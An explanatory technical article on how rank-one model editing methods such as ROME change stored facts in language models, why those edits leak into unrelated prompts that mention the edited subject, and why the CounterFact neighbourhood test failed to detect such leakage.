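# How rank-one fact edits leak into other prompts that mention the edited subject

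## What does a rank-one edit change in a language model?

A language model takes text and gives every possible next word a probability. It also learns facts from the large amounts of text it is trained on, so a good model continues "The Louvre is located in the city of" with "Paris". Some facts go out of date and others were wrong in the training text, but retraining a large model to correct one of them is rarely worth the computation. Model editing is an attempt to make the correction with less computation by altering a few of the model's weights (the numbers that training sets), so that one fact changes and everything else stays the same.

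Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME, edits a fact by rewriting a single matrix. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, more to study how models store facts than to provide a practical way of correcting them. Researchers still use it. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026) applied it to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-7b, two openly available models.

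The running example comes from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023). The researchers used ROME to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome in GPT-2-medium, a model with 355 million weights. They chose a false fact because training is unlikely to have taught it to the model, so if "Rome" appears afterwards, the edit is the likely cause. Once the text mentioned the Louvre, the edited model also completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome", which the researchers did not intend.

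Researchers in this field write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), here (Louvre, is located in, Paris). The edit keeps the subject and the relation but replaces the true object, o^c (Paris), with the edited object, o* (Rome).

### How a model gets from text to a prediction

A transformer language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 splits "The Space Needle" into "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". The last subject token is "le", and ROME designs its edit to change what the model computes at that position.

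For each token the model keeps a vector (a list of numbers) known as the hidden state. It starts out encoding only which token this is and where it stands in the text. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-weight model on which Meng and colleagues did most of their work. Each layer adds two further vectors to it:

h′ = h + a + m

Here h is the state before the layer, h′ is the state after it, a is the output of the layer's attention module, and m is the output of its MLP. Each layer adds to the state without overwriting it, so later layers can use what earlier ones added. This running sum is called the residual stream.

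Attention moves information between tokens. It computes what to add at each token from the hidden states of only that token and the ones before it. In "The Louvre is located in", the state at the end of "Louvre" can therefore depend only on "The Louvre", while the state at "in" can depend on the whole phrase. The model makes its prediction from the last layer's state at the last token, so information computed at "Louvre" can affect the answer only if attention carries it forward.

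The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the incoming vector x by a first matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix, W:

k = σ(W_in x), and then m = Wk

The vector k in the middle is longer than the hidden state, typically by a factor of four. ROME edits W in one layer and leaves the model's other weights unchanged.

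### The second matrix as a memory

The idea that a fact about a museum could be stored in W goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. They treated each row of a feed-forward layer's first matrix as a key that detects some pattern in the text, and the matching row of the second as a value that the layer adds when the pattern is present. To test this, they sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model, collected the training passages that activated each key most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns the passages shared. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and another to writing about television shows.

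ROME borrows the vocabulary but draws the units differently. Its key is the whole vector k that enters W, and its value is the whole vector that comes out. (Neither has anything to do with the "keys" and "values" inside attention.) On this view W is a linear associative memory, an old idea that Kohonen and Anderson each described in 1972. Put all the keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and the values that belong to them as the columns of V. Then W works as a memory for those pairs if

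WK ≈ V

With just two keys, (1, 0) and (0, 1), W can match both values exactly, because its first column is the value for the first key and its second column is the value for the second. A key of (½, ½) then returns half of each value added together. A real layer has to serve far more keys than it has dimensions, so it can't match every value exactly, which is why the relation is written with ≈ rather than =. ROME's derivation assumes that training makes W the best compromise in the least-squares sense, but no one has confirmed this from the weights. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the retrieval view as one interpretation of the layer.

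Meng and colleagues chose which layer and token to edit based on an experiment. They took 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and added random noise to the subject's name at the input, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored one hidden state at a time to its value from the run without noise. Restoring a single state at the last subject token, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token, across ten neighbouring layers at once, recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

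"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model knows about a subject when it reaches the end of the name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also conjectures that any one of the middle MLPs could hold a given fact equally well, so editing one would be enough. These findings describe averages, and there are exceptions. For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

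### ROME's three steps

The edit adds one new pair to the memory, a key k* that stands for the Louvre and a value v* that makes the model answer "Rome".

ROME starts with the key. It runs the model on short texts that end in the subject's name and records the vector that enters W at the last subject token (in layer 18, for GPT-2 XL). That vector shifts a little with whatever words come before the name, so ROME averages it over a number of random prefixes, which the model itself generates:

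k* = average over prefixes x of k(x + s)

*Rebuilding ROME* (2024) explains that averaging over prefixes keeps the key from representing only one phrasing of the query. The ROME paper describes the prefixes in two different ways. Its main text gives 50 sequences of 2 to 10 tokens, while its appendix gives 20, half of them 5 tokens long and half 10. The discrepancy probably matters little, since adding more or longer prefixes barely changed the overall score, though removing them all lowered it from 89.2 to 86.1 out of 100. The relation, here "is located in", plays no part in this step because the texts end at the subject's name.

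The relation comes in with the value. ROME looks for a vector z which, if W were to return it at the last subject token, would make the model continue "The Louvre is located in" with "Rome". It finds z by gradient descent, adjusting the vector in small steps (20 at most) while the model's weights stay fixed. The quantity it tries to make small has two parts:

L(z) = average of −log P(o* | prefix + prompt) + KL(edited ‖ original, on "{subject} is a")

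The first part shrinks as the edited object becomes more probable. It again averages over random prefixes so that the value works in varied contexts, but its prompt expresses only one relation. The z that minimises the whole expression becomes v*.

The second part penalizes changes in what the model takes the subject to be. ROME makes the same substitution in the prompt "{subject} is a", here "Louvre is a", and measures how far the model's next-token predictions move from those it made before. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. This is meant to prevent what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, where the model starts treating the subject as a different kind of thing. In a clear case they found with a fine-tuning method, a model that had learned that Liberty Island is in Scotland went on to describe the island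 as a university campus.

ROME includes a term to limit drift, but its edits still sometimes cause it. After an edit that made Microsoft the developer of *Sonic Drift 2*, a Sega video game, the model described the game in one continuation as a standard for Microsoft Office. The term covers only one prompt, so it helps preserve the fact that the Louvre is a museum, but not the year it opened or the name of its most famous painting. It also doesn't cover prompts that mention the Louvre next to a question about someone else.

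With both vectors in hand, ROME computes the new matrix directly:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

W is the old matrix and Ŵ is the new one. Wk* is the old matrix's output for the Louvre, so v* − Wk* is the difference between the wanted value and the old one. Λ is that difference divided by a single number, chosen so that Ŵk* equals v* exactly.

C is the key covariance, KKᵀ, which summarizes the directions that keys usually take. The keys a model stored in training are unknown, so Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 keys collected by running the model over Wikipedia articles, including every token and not just names. The inverse, C⁻¹, tilts the update away from directions that are common in ordinary text. Among all matrices that return v* for k*, Ŵ disturbs the stored pairs least, as measured by total squared error over K.

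The edit is called "rank one" because the term added to W is a column vector times a row vector. The row determines how much of the change a given key receives, and the column Λ determines the direction in which the output moves. For every token, the edit can only move the output of W along one fixed line, the line from the old Louvre value to the new one. A key that differs from k* may still receive some of the change, in proportion to how well it matches the row.

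Editing a fact in GPT-2 XL this way takes about two seconds on one graphics card. The edit works in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. This fits the design, because the key represents the subject of the edited sentence, and the two sentences have different subjects.

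### MEMIT, PMET and FT-L

Studies of leakage usually compare ROME with a few other editors. One is MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* to insert thousands of facts at once. MEMIT computes a target hidden state for the last subject token, then spreads the required change roughly equally across several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) still uses MEMIT to represent methods that first locate a fact and then edit it.

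PMET (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) refines the value by optimising the outputs of attention and the MLP together, then writing only the MLP's part into the weights. *PMET* argues that earlier methods optimise a layer's entire hidden state and so require the MLP to store information it doesn't need. This criticism fits MEMIT better than ROME, whose objective replaces only the MLP output.

FT-L fine-tunes one layer on the new fact, without using keys and values, and keeps each weight within a small distance of its original value. Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) adopted this constraint in *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models* after finding that fine-tuning without it left the model with almost no accuracy on the facts they had not meant to change.

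### What an edit should do, and two ways it can leak

A good edit has three properties. Efficacy means that the edit works on the prompt used to make it, so the model now gives "Rome" a higher probability than "Paris". Generalisation means that the edit also works on other wordings of the prompt, such as "The Louvre can be found in". Specificity is the degree to which the edit leaves everything else in the model unchanged. Terminology varies. Papers often call specificity "locality", and *Rebuilding ROME* uses "reliability" for efficacy, while Li and colleagues use it for efficacy and generalisation together.

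ROME does very well on efficacy and generalisation. Across 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL from CounterFact, a benchmark of false facts, Meng and colleagues found the edited object more probable than the true one in 100.0% of cases on the editing prompt and in 96.4% on paraphrases. The figures for FT-L were 99.1% and 48.7%. Specificity is harder to measure because it concerns every prompt other than the edited fact and its rewordings. A test can only sample those prompts, and a leak outside the sample won't lower the score.

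When specificity fails, an edit changes the model's output on a prompt it was not meant to affect. This is called leakage, or bleedover, and it can appear in the subject's other facts. An edit that moves the Louvre should change the model's answer about which country it is in, but not its answers about who designed its glass pyramid or when it opened. Deciding what an edit was meant to affect therefore takes some judgement. After ROME placed Liberty Island in Scotland, the model's output included Loch Lomond in the island's surroundings. Meng and colleagues counted this in the method's favour, as a sign that the model had connected the new location with its existing information about Scotland. Li and colleagues go further and make reasoning from the edited fact part of the goal. So a changed answer about the same subject counts as leakage only if it doesn't follow from the edit.

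Leakage can also affect questions about something else when the subject's name merely occurs in the text, as in the Obama example. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues offer this single case, found by inspection, as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such leakage happens. But it avoids the difficulty with the Loch Lomond example, because Obama's birthplace doesn't depend on the location of any museum, so "Rome" is wrong on any reading of the edit.

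## Why does the edit act wherever its subject appears?

ROME rewrites one matrix, and the model multiplies by that matrix at every token of every text, whether or not the text is about the Louvre's location, or about the Louvre at all. The edit's effect at a token depends only on the key the model computes there, and the update formula gives its exact size.

### The edit gain

Take the key k at any token. The old matrix returns Wk for it, and the new one returns

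Ŵk = Wk + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀk

The factor (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk is a single number that measures how well k matches the key of the edit. Writing out Λ and collecting the numbers gives

Ŵk − Wk = g(k) (v* − Wk*), where g(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*

The edit gain, g(k), is the share of the full change, v* − Wk*, that the key k receives. At a gain of 1 the token gets the entire edit, and at 0 it gets none. The gain can also exceed 1 or be negative, and a negative gain moves the output in the opposite direction. In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) define the same ratio, which they call "trigger strength", and measure it in a real model.

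If C were the identity matrix, the gain would be the cosine of the angle between k and k* times the ratio of their lengths. With the real C, two keys that agree only in directions common in ordinary text no longer count as very similar.

Suppose, for example, that keys have two dimensions and ordinary keys are typically twice as large along the first as along the second, so that C = diag(4, 1). If the Louvre's key is k* = (0.8, 0.6), then C⁻¹k* = (0.2, 0.6), and the denominator of the gain is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. For another subject with the key (0.9, 0.1), the numerator is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.24, so the gain is 0.46. For the Louvre in a slightly different context, with the key (0.78, 0.63), the numerator is 0.534 and the gain is 1.03.

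| Key | Gain with C = diag(4, 1) | Gain with C = identity |
|---|---|---|
| The Louvre, k* = (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1 |
| The Louvre in another context, (0.78, 0.63) | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| Another subject, (0.9, 0.1) | 0.46 | 0.78 |

The covariance cuts the other subject's gain from 0.78 to 0.46, because that subject's key resembles the Louvre's mainly in the first dimension. The Louvre's own gain, in the top row, is 1 for any C, because the numerator and denominator are the same number. ROME is designed to satisfy this condition, Ŵk* = v*, so estimating C from more keys cannot lower the gain there. A key close to k* also gets a gain close to 1 unless C⁻¹ greatly magnifies the small difference between the two keys.

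### Why the key leaves out the relation

In a model like GPT-2, the Louvre's key can't change with the question when the name comes first. A high gain at that key does harm because the edit then acts on "The Louvre was designed by" as well as "The Louvre is located in".

The reason is the causal mask, which limits attention to the current token and earlier ones. In Meng and colleagues' equations, the state at token i after the first layer therefore depends only on tokens 1 to i, and the same follows for every later layer.

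The prompts "The Louvre is located in" and "The Louvre was designed by" are identical up to the end of "Louvre", so every hidden state at that token and the key that enters W are identical too. This equality is exact and doesn't depend on how the model stores facts. Both prompts therefore have the same gain, whatever C is, and W returns the same altered vector for both. The relation affected only ROME's choice of v*, not when the model retrieves it.

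The edit acts just as strongly when the prompt is about something else. If a prompt mentions the Louvre and then asks where Obama was born, the question can't change the key at "Louvre" because it comes later, so the token gets the same share of the edit as it would in a question about museums. Because the edit depends on the name rather than the museum, even a different museum can trigger it. "The Louvre Abu Dhabi" begins with "The Louvre", so its key at the last token of "Louvre" is the same as the Paris museum's, although "Abu" and "Dhabi" have their own keys. A text that calls the Louvre "the museum with the glass pyramid" has different tokens with different keys, and the formula doesn't guarantee anything about how the edit will act there.

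Because the key doesn't distinguish one relation from another, edits to several facts about the same subject conflict. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, give the example of updating both the chief executive and the headquarters of Apple. MEMIT treats these as two pairs to store, but the pairs have the same key and different values, and no matrix can return two different vectors for one key. A variant called MEMIT-Merge avoids the conflict by optimising a single value for all the edited relations. On a benchmark of such edits, with the queries phrased as instructions to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Liu and colleagues found that this raised the success rate from 50.5% to 75.5%.

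### When the relation comes before the name

English often puts the relation before the subject, as in "The mother tongue of X is", so attention can carry "mother tongue" into the state at the end of X's name. The key may then differ from the one in "The birthplace of X is", so the exact argument no longer applies. In principle, an editor could use this difference to write a change that affects one of these prompts more than the other.

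ROME computes k* by averaging keys over random prefixes. Each key has a part that stays the same in every context and a part that depends on the prefix. Averaging keeps the first part and mostly cancels the second, so k* retains little that could distinguish one relation from another. Because the gain is linear in k, the average gain over the sampled prefixes equals the gain of the average key, which is exactly 1. Individual prefixes get slightly more or less than the full edit.

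(This depends on the prefixes being random. An implementation that kept "The mother tongue of" in front of the name in every text would preserve its effect on the key, since words that never vary survive the average.)

Guo and colleagues calculate what happens when the key comes from just one context. Suppose that, after accounting for C⁻¹, the part of the key specific to that context is orthogonal to the part shared across contexts and β times as long. The average gain over the other contexts then falls to 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.8 for β = 0.5 and 0.5 for β = 1. They regard this as a defect to repair, because an edit with a low gain on paraphrases doesn't generalise. But the same loss would usefully limit leakage when the other contexts concern other relations. Averaging over prefixes makes ROME's edits work in many contexts, whichever relation those contexts concern.

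### How similar are the keys in real models?

How far the edit spreads when other words come before the subject's name has to be measured. It depends on how much those words change the key and on how far apart the keys of different subjects are.

Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models*, looked at the first of these in Llama3-8B-Instruct. They put the same subject into different prompt templates and compared the hidden states at the end of the name, in the shallowest layer that MEMIT edits. The states were highly similar across all the templates, and more than half of the model's attention went to the subject's tokens. Sun and colleagues conclude that the key mostly encodes the subject and depends little on the prompt. But the causal mask forces the states to be identical for any template that opens with the name, so only the templates with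 text before the name provide evidence for this conclusion.

Liu and colleagues took 200 samples from the same benchmark of several edits per subject and wrote each fact as a statement, a question and an instruction. They then measured the cosine similarity of the keys, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

| Model | Same fact, different form | Different subjects |
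|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.88 to 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | above 0.84 | about 0.11 |

A subject's key hardly changes when a whole instruction precedes the name, and its similarity to another subject's key is close to zero. The similarity between subjects was also close to zero in a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, and across several neighbouring layers of the smaller one.

These figures don't show how far the key moves when the relation comes before the subject and changes, for example from "CEO" to "headquarters". In Liu and colleagues' example, "the CEO of" precedes "Apple" in the statement, the question and the instruction, so the comparison shows only that the rest of the wording matters little. Measuring the effect of the relation would take only a few forward passes per subject, comparing the gain for "The mother tongue of X" with the gain for "The birthplace of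 X".

The other subject's gain in the worked example was implausibly high because the keys had only two dimensions, which makes it hard for two directions to have low similarity. The keys of a real model have thousands of dimensions, and the similarity between subjects is low. With keys of equal length and C set to the identity, a cosine of 0.04 means a gain of 0.04, so there is little leakage for the covariance to prevent. Liu and colleagues even call the covariance redundant for protecting other subjects. Their editor, RoSE, replaces C with the identity. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its accuracy on unrelated facts was 63.3%, compared with 63.8% for MEMIT-Merge and 64.3% for the unedited model.

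Subjects with similar names are an exception. The keys of "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" have a cosine of around 0.5. When Liu and colleagues edited the model to attribute the release of the iPhone 16 to Elon Musk, it also attributed the iPhone 11 to Musk or his company Tesla. This happened with both MEMIT-Merge, which uses the covariance, and RoSE, which doesn't, so the covariance didn't separate the two keys. This is only one example, but it fits the gain, because when two keys overlap this much, a good part of any edit to one also applies to the other.

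Liu and colleagues also argue that the covariance does harm when only the wording around the subject changes. Because C⁻¹ magnifies directions that are rare in ordinary text, it can turn a slight difference between two keys into a larger difference in what the edit writes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector written at the subject changed by an average of 26.1 between forms of the fact with the covariance and 17.4 with the identity, while the figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were 2.6 and 2.2. The worked example shows a small version of this effect, since the second Louvre key's gain differs from 1 by 0.027 with the covariance and by 0.002 without it, but the key still receives essentially the whole edit.

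### A test from diffusion language models

If the causal mask keeps the relation out of the key, the key should include the relation in a model without that mask, such as a masked diffusion language model. GPT-2 and the other models discussed so far are autoregressive, which means that they predict each token from the ones to its left. A masked diffusion model fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the visible tokens on both sides. When it fills in the word after "The Louvre is located in", its state at "Louvre" can therefore depend on "located in".

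Guo and colleagues examined two such models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They hid the subject in LLaDA-8B's input, then restored parts of the computation at the subject's position. The ROME experiments had used a similar method, but with noise. Restoring the first layer's attention together with the next eight MLPs recovered 94% of the lost probability. When the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation words in that first layer, 84% of the layer's effect remained, compared with 21% when they could attend only within the subject's name. So the first attention layer brings the relation to the subject's position, and the MLPs receive a mixture of the two.

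They also tested directly, in Dream-7B-Instruct, whether the vector at the subject identifies the relation. Given a query such as "For A, identify the director", they took the vector at the film's title and found its closest match among four stored sentences about the same film, one each for its director, composer, screenwriter and producer. On queries about a single film, the state after the first layer matched the right sentence 54.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Subtracting the contribution of the relation words lowered this to 27.1%. With the key of the next layer's MLP, the kind of vector ROME uses, the figures were 41.8% before the subtraction and 30.2% after. An autoregressive model could do no better than chance with these wordings, because the title comes before the relation in both the query and the sentences.

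An edit to such a model should then be more closely tied to the wording it was made with, and the measured gains are consistent with this. With a ROME edit to LLaDA-8B, averaged over 1,000 facts, Guo and colleagues found a gain of 0.61 on paraphrases of the edited fact, 0.08 on reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, and 0.03 on CounterFact prompts about other subjects. Each gain was measured at the prompt token that responded most. The edits also transferred poorly. The new object ranked above the old one on only 53.7% of CounterFact paraphrases in LLaDA-8B and 72.1% in Dream-7B, compared with a published 98.0% for ROME in the autoregressive GPT-J. This comparison is loose because the models differ in more than the mask, but the gap is in the direction the explanation predicts.

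The choice of token gives another hint. In an autoregressive model, the edit has to go at the last subject token, because in "Space Needle" the model's representation of "Space" can't depend on the "Needle" that follows. In LLaDA-8B, which isn't autoregressive, editing at the first subject token worked on the original prompt in 97.5% of held-out cases, compared with 98.2% for the last. The success rate on paraphrases was lower, at 67.6% for the first token and 82.1% for the last.

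None of these results measures leakage to the subject's other facts. Guo and colleagues' neighbourhood prompts concern similar subjects, and their other locality test uses unrelated prompts. They therefore don't test the prediction of most interest here, that relocating the Louvre in a diffusion model should disturb what the model says about its architect less than it would in GPT-2. Their proposed editor might even undo this predicted advantage. To improve performance on paraphrases, it averages the key over versions of the sentence in which 40% or 70% of the relation's words are hidden, which should bring the key closer to one that represents the subject alone.

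Their results on the covariance disagree with those of Liu and colleagues. Dropping it in LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model, lowered the share of unrelated prompts with an unchanged top prediction from 88.0% to 83.4% and success on paraphrases from 65.3% to 59.6%. This suggests that the covariance helps an edit carry over to new wordings, but the other study finds that it hurts. The settings are very different, since the LLaDA-8B study edited one fact at a time and the other edited several facts about one subject in autoregressive models. No one has run both in the same model. The disagreement concerns other subjects and small changes in wording, and doesn't affect the gain at k*, which is 1 on either account.

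### The same vector can lead to different answers

A gain of 1 determines the vector that W returns at "Louvre", but it doesn't determine the model's next word, because later layers can use the same vector differently after "is located in" and after "was designed by".

When the gain is close to zero, it is a good guide to an edit's effect. Edits to LLaDA-8B had a gain of 0.08 on reversed questions, and accuracy on those questions barely changed, from 22.4% to 22.5%. When Guo and colleagues added a second edit keyed on the object, the gain rose to 0.56 and accuracy to 42.0%.

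When the gain is higher, it predicts the answer less well. Their full editor barely changed the gain on paraphrases, from 0.609 to 0.624, but the new object's average lead over the old one grew from 1.50 to 3.31 in log-probability. The new object thus went from about 4 times as probable as the old one to about 27 times. The difference came from the value, which the full editor had optimised over more versions of the sentence.

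The evidence is mixed on whether an edit also affects the subject's other relations. Liu and colleagues compared the gradients for pairs of edits that shared a subject but changed different relations. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the gradients were nearly at right angles, with average cosines between 0.04 and 0.08. A small step towards the new answer for one relation should therefore have little effect on the new answer for the other. This suggests that an edit moving the subject to Rome might leave the model's answer about its architect unchanged.

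Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the finished value and measured how much it could take before the model stopped giving the edited object. For a single edit in the same model, the limit averaged 92.9, far more than the shift of 26.1 they had found between wordings. They interpret this as overfitting, in which the edit is so strong that the model tends to produce the new object whenever the subject comes up. "Rome" would then be a likely answer to almost anything about the Louvre. However, they ran the noise test only on prompts in the original edited form, so it shows how much noise "Rome" withstands after "is located in" but not whether "Rome" also appears after "was designed by".

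## Why did the standard neighbourhood test miss the leakage?

In 2022, the main evidence that ROME left other facts unchanged came from prompts that never mention the edited subject. The edit acts where the subject's name appears, so it has little effect on these prompts. Other editors showed serious faults on the same prompts, which is partly why ROME looked so good.

### What a CounterFact record contains

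Meng and colleagues built CounterFact to test whether an editing method can insert facts to which the model initially assigns low probability. It has 21,919 records, each with one false fact to insert and several sets of prompts for checking the result. The facts and the templates for phrasing them come from ParaRel, an earlier collection of paraphrased prompts.

Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues print one record in full. It changes the mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux, a French actress, from French to English.

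| Part of the record | Example | Who the prompts are about |
|---|---|---|
| Editing prompt | "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" | Darrieux |
| Two paraphrase prompts | "Danielle Darrieux, a native", after an unrelated sentence | Darrieux |
| Ten neighbourhood prompts | "The native language of Montesquieu is" | Other French speakers |
| Generation prompts | "Danielle Darrieux was born in" | Darrieux |

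Meng and colleagues found the neighbours by searching Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and true object. They then sampled ten prompts about those subjects. The ten in this record cover eight people, including Montesquieu, Léon Blum and the politician François Bayrou, who appears three times. "French" should remain the answer to all ten, because Darrieux's mother tongue doesn't affect anyone else's.

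The Neighbourhood Score (NS) is the share of these prompts on which the true object is still more probable than the edited one after the edit:

P(o^c) > P(o*)

The Neighbourhood Magnitude (NM) is the average of P(o^c) − P(o*) over the same prompts. Suppose the edited model gives "French" a probability of 0.40 and "English" 0.05 after "The native language of Montesquieu is". The prompt then counts as a success for NS and contributes a difference of 0.35 to NM.

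### The scores that made ROME look specific

Meng and colleagues ran 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL and 2,000 on GPT-J. They compared ROME with FT-L, with fine-tuning that had no limit on the weight changes, and with MEND, which trains a second network to turn a gradient into a weight update. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each editor succeeded.

| Editor | Paraphrases, GPT-2 XL | NS, GPT-2 XL | Paraphrases, GPT-J | NS, GPT-J |
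|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.7 | 78.1 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| ROME | 96.4 | 75.4 | 99.1 | 78.9 |
| FT-L | 48.7 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 78.6 |
| Fine-tuning, no limit | 87.9 | 40.4 | 96.6 | 10.3 |
| MEND | 65.4 | 37.9 | 53.6 | 53.9 |

The unedited GPT-2 XL has an NS of 78.1 rather than 100 because it already gives the false object a higher probability than the true one on about a fifth of the prompts. The useful baseline is therefore the unedited model's score. Compared with that baseline, ROME lowered NS by only 2.7 points on GPT-2 XL and 4.1 on GPT-J. NM fell from 5.0 to 4.2 percentage points on GPT-2 XL and from 7.3 to 5.2 on GPT-J.

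An editor that does nothing keeps the unedited model's NS, so a high NS alone doesn't show that an editor works well. Knowledge Neurons, one of the methods compared, had an NS of 72.9 on GPT-2 XL, but its edits succeeded on only 28.7% of the editing prompts. Meng and colleagues therefore used the harmonic mean of efficacy, paraphrase success and NS as an overall score, which is low if any of the three is low. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 89.2 overall and the next-best editor, FT-L, scored 66.9.

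The alternatives to ROME performed badly. Unconstrained fine-tuning generalised well to paraphrases, but on GPT-J it left the wrong object more probable than the correct one on almost 90% of the neighbourhood prompts. FT-L damaged the neighbours less, but its edits failed on more than half the paraphrases. By the standards of the time, Meng and colleagues had good reason to say that only ROME achieved both generalisation and specificity.

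### Why test the neighbours?

CounterFact's neighbours improved on the unrelated facts in an older set of factual questions, Zero-Shot Relation Extraction (zsRE). Meng and colleagues used 10,000 zsRE records, each with a fact to insert and an unrelated question. One record pairs a question about the Panzer 58, a Swiss tank, with one about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike.

GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of the unrelated questions correctly both before and after ROME's edits. Every editor in the comparison scored between 23.2% and 24.9%. Even unconstrained fine-tuning, which nearly halved NS, lowered the zsRE score by only one point. Meng and colleagues concluded that the zsRE score was not a sensitive measure of damage.

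In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) give another reason to distrust this kind of score. They asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 of zsRE's unrelated questions, and its answers agreed with the dataset's on only about 33% of them, as judged by another language model. They then applied a common form of the accuracy score, which feeds the model the dataset's answer one token at a time and counts how often it predicts the next token correctly. The model scored 40.6% on the questions it had answered correctly and 37.6% on the rest. Its score was only about three points higher when it knew the fact, so an edit that erased the fact might hardly change the score.

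Meng and colleagues chose neighbours because they thought bleedover was "most likely to occur on related neighboring subjects". They expected subjects that share a property to have similar internal representations in the model, and so to be more exposed to a linear edit. This makes sense if W is a memory, since a key that resembles k* receives part of the change meant for k*.

The key most similar to Darrieux's key in the edited prompt is her key in another prompt. The other French speakers share her mother tongue but not her name, so the edit probably changes the output for their keys very little.

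Facts about the edited subject do seem more fragile than other facts. In *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made 1,000 edits to LLaMA-3 8B with each of several editors, including ROME. For each edit, they checked one other fact about the same subject and one fact with a different subject, relation and object. The edits damaged the same-subject facts more. This doesn't directly refute the assumption behind CounterFact, because the comparison facts were unrelated to the edit and so weren't neighbours in CounterFact's sense.

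Neighbourhood prompts probably revealed leakage in the other editors because they share their relation with the edit. Fine-tuning on "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" can make "English" more probable after any prompt about a mother tongue, because nothing in the method ties the change to her name, as ROME does. The test was therefore good at finding leakage through the relation, which ROME's design largely avoids, but poor at finding leakage through the subject.

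### How an edit could leak everywhere and still score well

Imagine an editor that makes GPT-2 XL answer "English" to every question that mentions Danielle Darrieux, including questions about her films or about Obama's birthplace, and changes nothing else. It would succeed on every editing prompt and every paraphrase. None of the neighbourhood prompts mentions her, so its NS would be 78.1, the same as the unedited model's. The overall score would be

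3 / (1/100 + 1/100 + 1/78.1) = 91.5

That is higher than ROME's 89.2, although the editor has ruined almost everything the model could say about her.

CounterFact also has a fluency score, which falls when generated text becomes repetitive. It would probably detect an editor that crude, but it wouldn't detect one that produced fluent text with wrong facts. ROME's edits are not this indiscriminate, but NS couldn't have shown whether they were.

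Detecting the leakage requires prompts that contain the subject's name. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues created CounterFact+ by adding the name to each neighbourhood prompt, placing the edited statement in front of it. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) also reports that specificity fails when the edited subject appears in the context.

### What a comparison of two words leaves out

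GPT-2 chooses its next token from about 50,000, but NS and NM use the probabilities of only the true and edited objects. Take an edit that moves the Louvre to Rome, and a neighbourhood prompt asking for the city of another Paris landmark. With invented probabilities, the results might look like this:

| | Paris | Rome | Vatican | NS | Contribution to NM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.00 | Success | 0.29 |
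| After edit A | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.40 | Success | 0.01 |
| After edit B | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.40 | Success | 0.29 |

After each edit, "Vatican" is the most probable of the three answers, but NS still records a success. NM detects the leakage from edit A because "Paris" became less probable. It doesn't detect the leakage from edit B, where "Vatican" gained its probability from words outside the comparison.

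The choice of "Vatican" is based on the real Louvre edit. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues found that after this edit, mentioning the museum also raised the model's scores for words related to Rome. They therefore proposed a measure based on KL divergence, which covers every possible next token.

Liu, Xu and colleagues make a similar objection, calling the two-object comparison "overly permissive". They also describe a problem with answers of several tokens, which arises because some versions of the test compare the average probability of the tokens in each answer. Suppose an edit changes someone's workplace from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After "Massachusetts", "Institute of Technology" is a likely continuation whatever the question was, so the average depends partly on how predictable the institution's name is. A change in what the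 model says about a neighbour's workplace may then have little effect on the result.

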